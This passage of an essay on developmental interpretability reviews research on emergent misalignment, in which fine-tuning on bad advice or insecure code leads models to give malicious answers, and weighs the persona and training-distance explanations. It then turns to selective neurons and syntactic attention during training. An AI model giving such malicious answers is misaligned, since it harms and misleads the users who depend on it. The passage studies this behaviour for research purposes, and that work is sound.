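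Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a rival account based on how close a prompt is to the training data. They ran the model, before fine-tuning, on the training prompts and 822 others, and measured how far the activations for each of the others lay from the training average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to draw more malicious answers. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the models that had not been fine-tuned.

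We would expect this from the two-weight model, where the side effect grows with the overlap between inputs. But the correlation of −0.73 makes the relationship look tighter than it is for single prompts, because Li and colleagues first averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances. They also reported the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest, though many other layers showed the same trend.

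Distance may also be a proxy for how much freedom a prompt gives the model in how to answer. Three of the four datasets consisted of advice, and prompts that gave more freedom tended to lie closer to them. Such prompts may leave more room for malicious answers. The insecure-code data did not show this pattern, so this freedom cannot explain every result.

Distance from the training prompts predicts where a new behaviour will spread but not what it will be. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the correct and incorrect datasets for each subject used the same questions, so both were equally distant from any other prompt. Only the incorrect answers caused misalignment. An explanation of the misalignment therefore has to account for the answers as well as the distance.

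For one of their two arguments against the persona account, Li and colleagues told a model to play an evil character, without fine-tuning it. A prompt's distance from the training data did not predict how malicious the model's answers were. They conclude that fine-tuning does something other than switch the model to an evil persona. The result counts against a complete switch that affects every answer equally, but fine-tuning might activate a persona more strongly on prompts that resemble the training data.

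Li and colleagues also dispute an earlier claim by Soligo and colleagues that different bad datasets change a model's activations in nearly the same direction. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, they found a similarity of 0.77 between models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between models trained on bad medical advice and insecure code. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice, that model became more misaligned. This is good evidence that no single direction explains every case. Wang and colleagues had a conflicting result, finding the toxic persona feature active in every misaligned model they examined, but they studied OpenAI's models and used a different method.

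The format of the data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote some datasets so that the same content appeared either as advice or as code, and the code versions caused 52.5 per cent less misalignment on average. A complete account would have to explain both this result and the effect of the toxic persona feature. A useful test would measure whether that feature becomes more active on prompts closer to the training data. If it does, the two accounts may describe the same process, with a prompt's distance from the training data predicting where the persona appears.

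The way researchers choose features can also favour the persona account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a procedure that ranks features by how much fine-tuning changed them, then selects some by hand, giving priority to those whose descriptions mention content such as toxic material or uncensored personas. A list made this way will contain persona-like features whether or not they cause the misalignment. It is safer to test the effects of candidate features before interpreting them, as Wang and colleagues did.

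### Interpretability creationism

Naomi Saphra works in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she complains that her colleagues usually examine only the finished model, and compares them to people who explained animals without considering evolution. Europeans once believed, for instance, that a cuckoo's egg honoured the bird whose nest it appeared in. Saphra calls explanations "just-so stories" when they assume, because it makes intuitive sense, that a finished model needs a structure it contains.

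She lists other possibilities, all of which have counterparts in biology. A structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because the model used it early in training and later stopped. It may have been a step towards something else, or have competed with a better structure. It may also be a side effect of training and never have been useful.

Common methods for studying a finished model can miss these possibilities. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes one such method, called probing. A researcher trains a small program to predict some property of a text, such as which words are nouns, from the model's activations. If the program succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

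A stronger method is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower's location and saves the activation of one component. She then runs the model on a similar sentence about the Colosseum and replaces the same component's activation with the saved one. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component affects how this model produces the answer. But the result does not show why the model developed the component, or whether the model could have learned the task equally well without it.

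Saphra accepts that some questions can be answered without knowing how something developed. Long before Darwin, people knew that eyes were for seeing, and researchers can show that a particular neuron responds to a particular kind of word by studying only the finished model. She also accepts that watching a model develop cannot by itself prove what caused what.

### Neurons that prefer one kind of image

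Saphra's best-known example is about networks that sort images into classes such as cats and cars. Some neurons in these networks respond much more to one class than to others, and researchers have often treated these selective neurons as the key to how the networks work.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need them. They measured the selectivity of a neuron as

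(*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*)

where *m* is its average activity for its favourite class and *r* its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. They then added a penalty for selectivity to the training objective, so that gradient descent reduced it while also teaching the network to classify images.

This avoids two problems with removing neurons from a finished network. The rest of the network developed with those neurons in place, so it may fail without them even if a network that never had them would do well. And if several neurons do the same job, removing one may have no effect even though the job is essential.

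In one network, a moderate penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether selectivity had shifted from single neurons to combinations of them, and found that the penalty reduced it there too. A much stronger penalty lowered accuracy. In two other networks, they could greatly reduce selectivity with little or no loss of accuracy, but accuracy did not improve.

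In the 2025 Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra says that preventing these neurons from developing improves performance. This claim is too general, because performance improved in only one of the three networks, and only when the penalty was not too strong. The experiments do support the weaker claim that networks develop more selectivity than they need.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why networks develop it at all. They trained a larger network, ResNet-50, for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. In its early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and fell over the next few. When they applied a strong penalty from the start, the network became less accurate and stayed that way. When they applied the same penalty from the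 fifth epoch, accuracy hardly changed:

| Network | Penalty on selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Moderate, from the start | Rose by 2 points |
| ResNet20 | Enough to cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 | None |
| VGG16 | Enough to cut selectivity by a factor of 5 | Fell by 0.5 per cent |
| ResNet-50, early and middle layers | Strong, from the start | Fell clearly |
| ResNet-50, early and middle layers | Strong, from epoch 5 | Almost none |

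Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective neurons in these layers are useful at first and vestigial later. In the last layers, which determine the class, they remain important throughout. The two studies are consistent, because a weak penalty from the start made little difference to ResNet-50 either.

Ranadive and colleagues call early selectivity "critical", which is a little too strong. When they lifted the penalty on selectivity after the first few epochs, the network recovered, though this took more than 20 epochs. A strong penalty may also, for reasons unrelated to selectivity, disrupt a network that has barely begun to learn. Ruling this out would require an equally strong penalty on some other property during the same first epoch.

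### Attention to grammar

Saphra's other main example comes from masked language models such as BERT, which learn by filling in words hidden during training. These models contain attention heads, components that determine how much each word in a sentence influences the processing of the others. In 2019, Clark and colleagues observed that some heads focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, a pattern called syntactic attention. The same year, Voita and colleagues found that removing such heads from a trained model did more damage than removing others. Both results suggested that the models use syntactic attention to handle grammar.

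Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, including Saphra, first found evidence against this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). They compared 25 versions of BERT that differed in their random starting weights. Versions with more syntactic attention were not noticeably better at grammar or at predicting words. But with 25 models, a correlation has to be about 0.4 to pass the usual significance test, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest link.

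The history of training gave a clearer picture. About 20,000 steps into training, syntactic attention rose abruptly. Soon afterwards the model became much better at a grammar test, in which it has to give a higher probability to the correct sentence of a pair. The same order appeared in each of the three runs they trained. But one change can precede another without causing it, so Chen and colleagues also changed the training objective to discourage or encourage syntactic attention. These were the average results after 100,000 steps:

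| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words (lower is better) | Score on grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When Chen and colleagues discouraged syntactic attention throughout training, the sudden improvement in grammar did not occur. They conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. The scores support a weaker claim, because the model still scored 67 per cent where guessing would give 50, keeping about 70 per cent of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually developed other ways to represent some of the grammar.

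The penalty may also have deprived the model of useful information, because it discouraged attending to grammatically related words for any reason, and those are often the most useful words for guessing a hidden one. This could account for some of the damage. A fairer comparison would include a model that had to ignore equally informative words with no grammatical connection.

When Chen and colleagues encouraged syntactic attention, the grammar score did not change and the model became worse at its main task. Penalizing it briefly at the start of training slightly improved the loss, perhaps because the model first learned another strategy that syntactic attention would have crowded out. This advantage faded with longer training. If the penalty lasted too long, the usual abrupt rise in syntactic attention never came, even after they removed the penalty. As with the citrate-eating bacteria,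 earlier history affected what could develop later.

### What each test can show

Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* uses a puzzle about birds as its model for good evidence. The tawny-flanked prinia, an African species, lays eggs with markings unique to each female. European scientists assumed that the markings were camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed that they help the prinia tell her own eggs from those the cuckoo finch lays in her nest.

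Several kinds of evidence later supported him. Birds that the cuckoo finch often exploits have more individual markings than other birds. Where people have introduced host species to islands without such parasites, the elaborate markings have gradually disappeared. The kittiwake's loss of eggshell removal is the same kind of evidence, but here biologists could observe the change as it happened.

Saphra sorts evidence about AI models in a similar way, by whether researchers observe a structure, compare it across models or intervene on it, and by whether they study a finished model or its training. The main tests have different weaknesses:

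| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Observing a finished model | That a structure exists | Whether the model uses it |
| Editing a finished model | That changing the structure changes the output | Whether the model had to develop it, and whether the edit disrupted something else |
| Comparing checkpoints | Whether structure and ability appear together, and in what order | Whether one caused the other |
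| Comparing runs with different random starts | Whether models with more of the structure have more of the ability | Weak links, and other causes of both |
| Changing the training | Whether preventing the structure prevents the ability | Other effects of the same change |

Checkpoints can rule out an explanation even when they cannot prove one. Saphra and her co-authors found that text classifiers trained from different random starts fell into groups that handled new examples differently. They suspected that the models were stuck in their groups, but one group might have consisted of slower models that would eventually join the other. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either group became more firmly attached to it as training continued, though some other models moved to the better group.

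Researchers learn more by combining tests. *How a model got its weights* (Trott, 2026) describes a study of how small language models handle ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, two attention heads began to focus on the informative word about when the model began to separate the meanings. Trott and his co-author then disabled heads like these at each checkpoint. Early in training, before the model could separate the meanings, this made no difference, as expected. Later, it reduced performance more than disabling random heads did.

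This makes it likely that the heads help to separate meanings, but not that this is their specific function. When the researchers altered the sentences, the heads in small models often stopped attending to the right word, so they may do something simpler, such as attending to the previous word. In larger models, disabling one head had less effect because others did similar work. Trott acknowledges both limitations.

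Researchers can also compare a trained network with an untrained one. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that sparse autoencoders and some other methods produce plausible interpretations even of networks whose weights are still random. Like neutral evolution in genetics, an untrained network shows what researchers would find if training had done nothing. *Position* also reports that two sparse autoencoders with different random starts can learn different features. A persona feature is therefore more convincing if it appears again with a new autoencoder, though the steering experiments of Wang and colleagues already show that the persona feature they found affects behaviour.

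### Missing records

Biderman, Saphra and colleagues argue that a science of AI has to explain how training produces behaviour. They complain that researchers usually study a single model, often at a single checkpoint, and that developers correct faults afterwards without asking how they arose. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "female" to users' prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, agrees that most interpretability research still treats a trained model as static.

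Biderman and colleagues judge progress by whether researchers can predict a property of a model before training ends, change the course of training when it goes wrong, and eventually design training that produces the properties they want. Prediction also helps guard against just-so stories, and they give an example from their own field. Researchers predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. The first experiments found no such effect, but later ones with better methods did. The researchers had kept the same prediction and improved the test, rather than replacing one story with another.

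Some people who work on AI safety reply that developers have to reduce harm now and cannot wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues accept that quick repairs are often necessary. One such repair used 200 harmless examples to reverse emergent misalignment, although researchers still disagree about its cause. Without knowing the cause, they cannot easily predict whether the misalignment would return after further training.

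The larger obstacle is access. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely release checkpoints from the middle of training, and that researchers see multiple training runs of a large model even less often. Outsiders therefore rely on public collections such as MultiBERTs, which supplied the 25 versions of BERT, and Pythia, which includes checkpoints from models of several sizes.

Most of these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and it is unclear how well the results carry over. Trott finds that larger models with different random starts make more similar predictions than smaller ones, which suggests that a single run of a large model may be fairly typical, although models can give similar answers through different internal processes. Small models are also an imperfect substitute for studying a large model's own training. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that checkpoints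 saved partway through a model's training predict what it will finally memorise better than smaller, fully trained models do.
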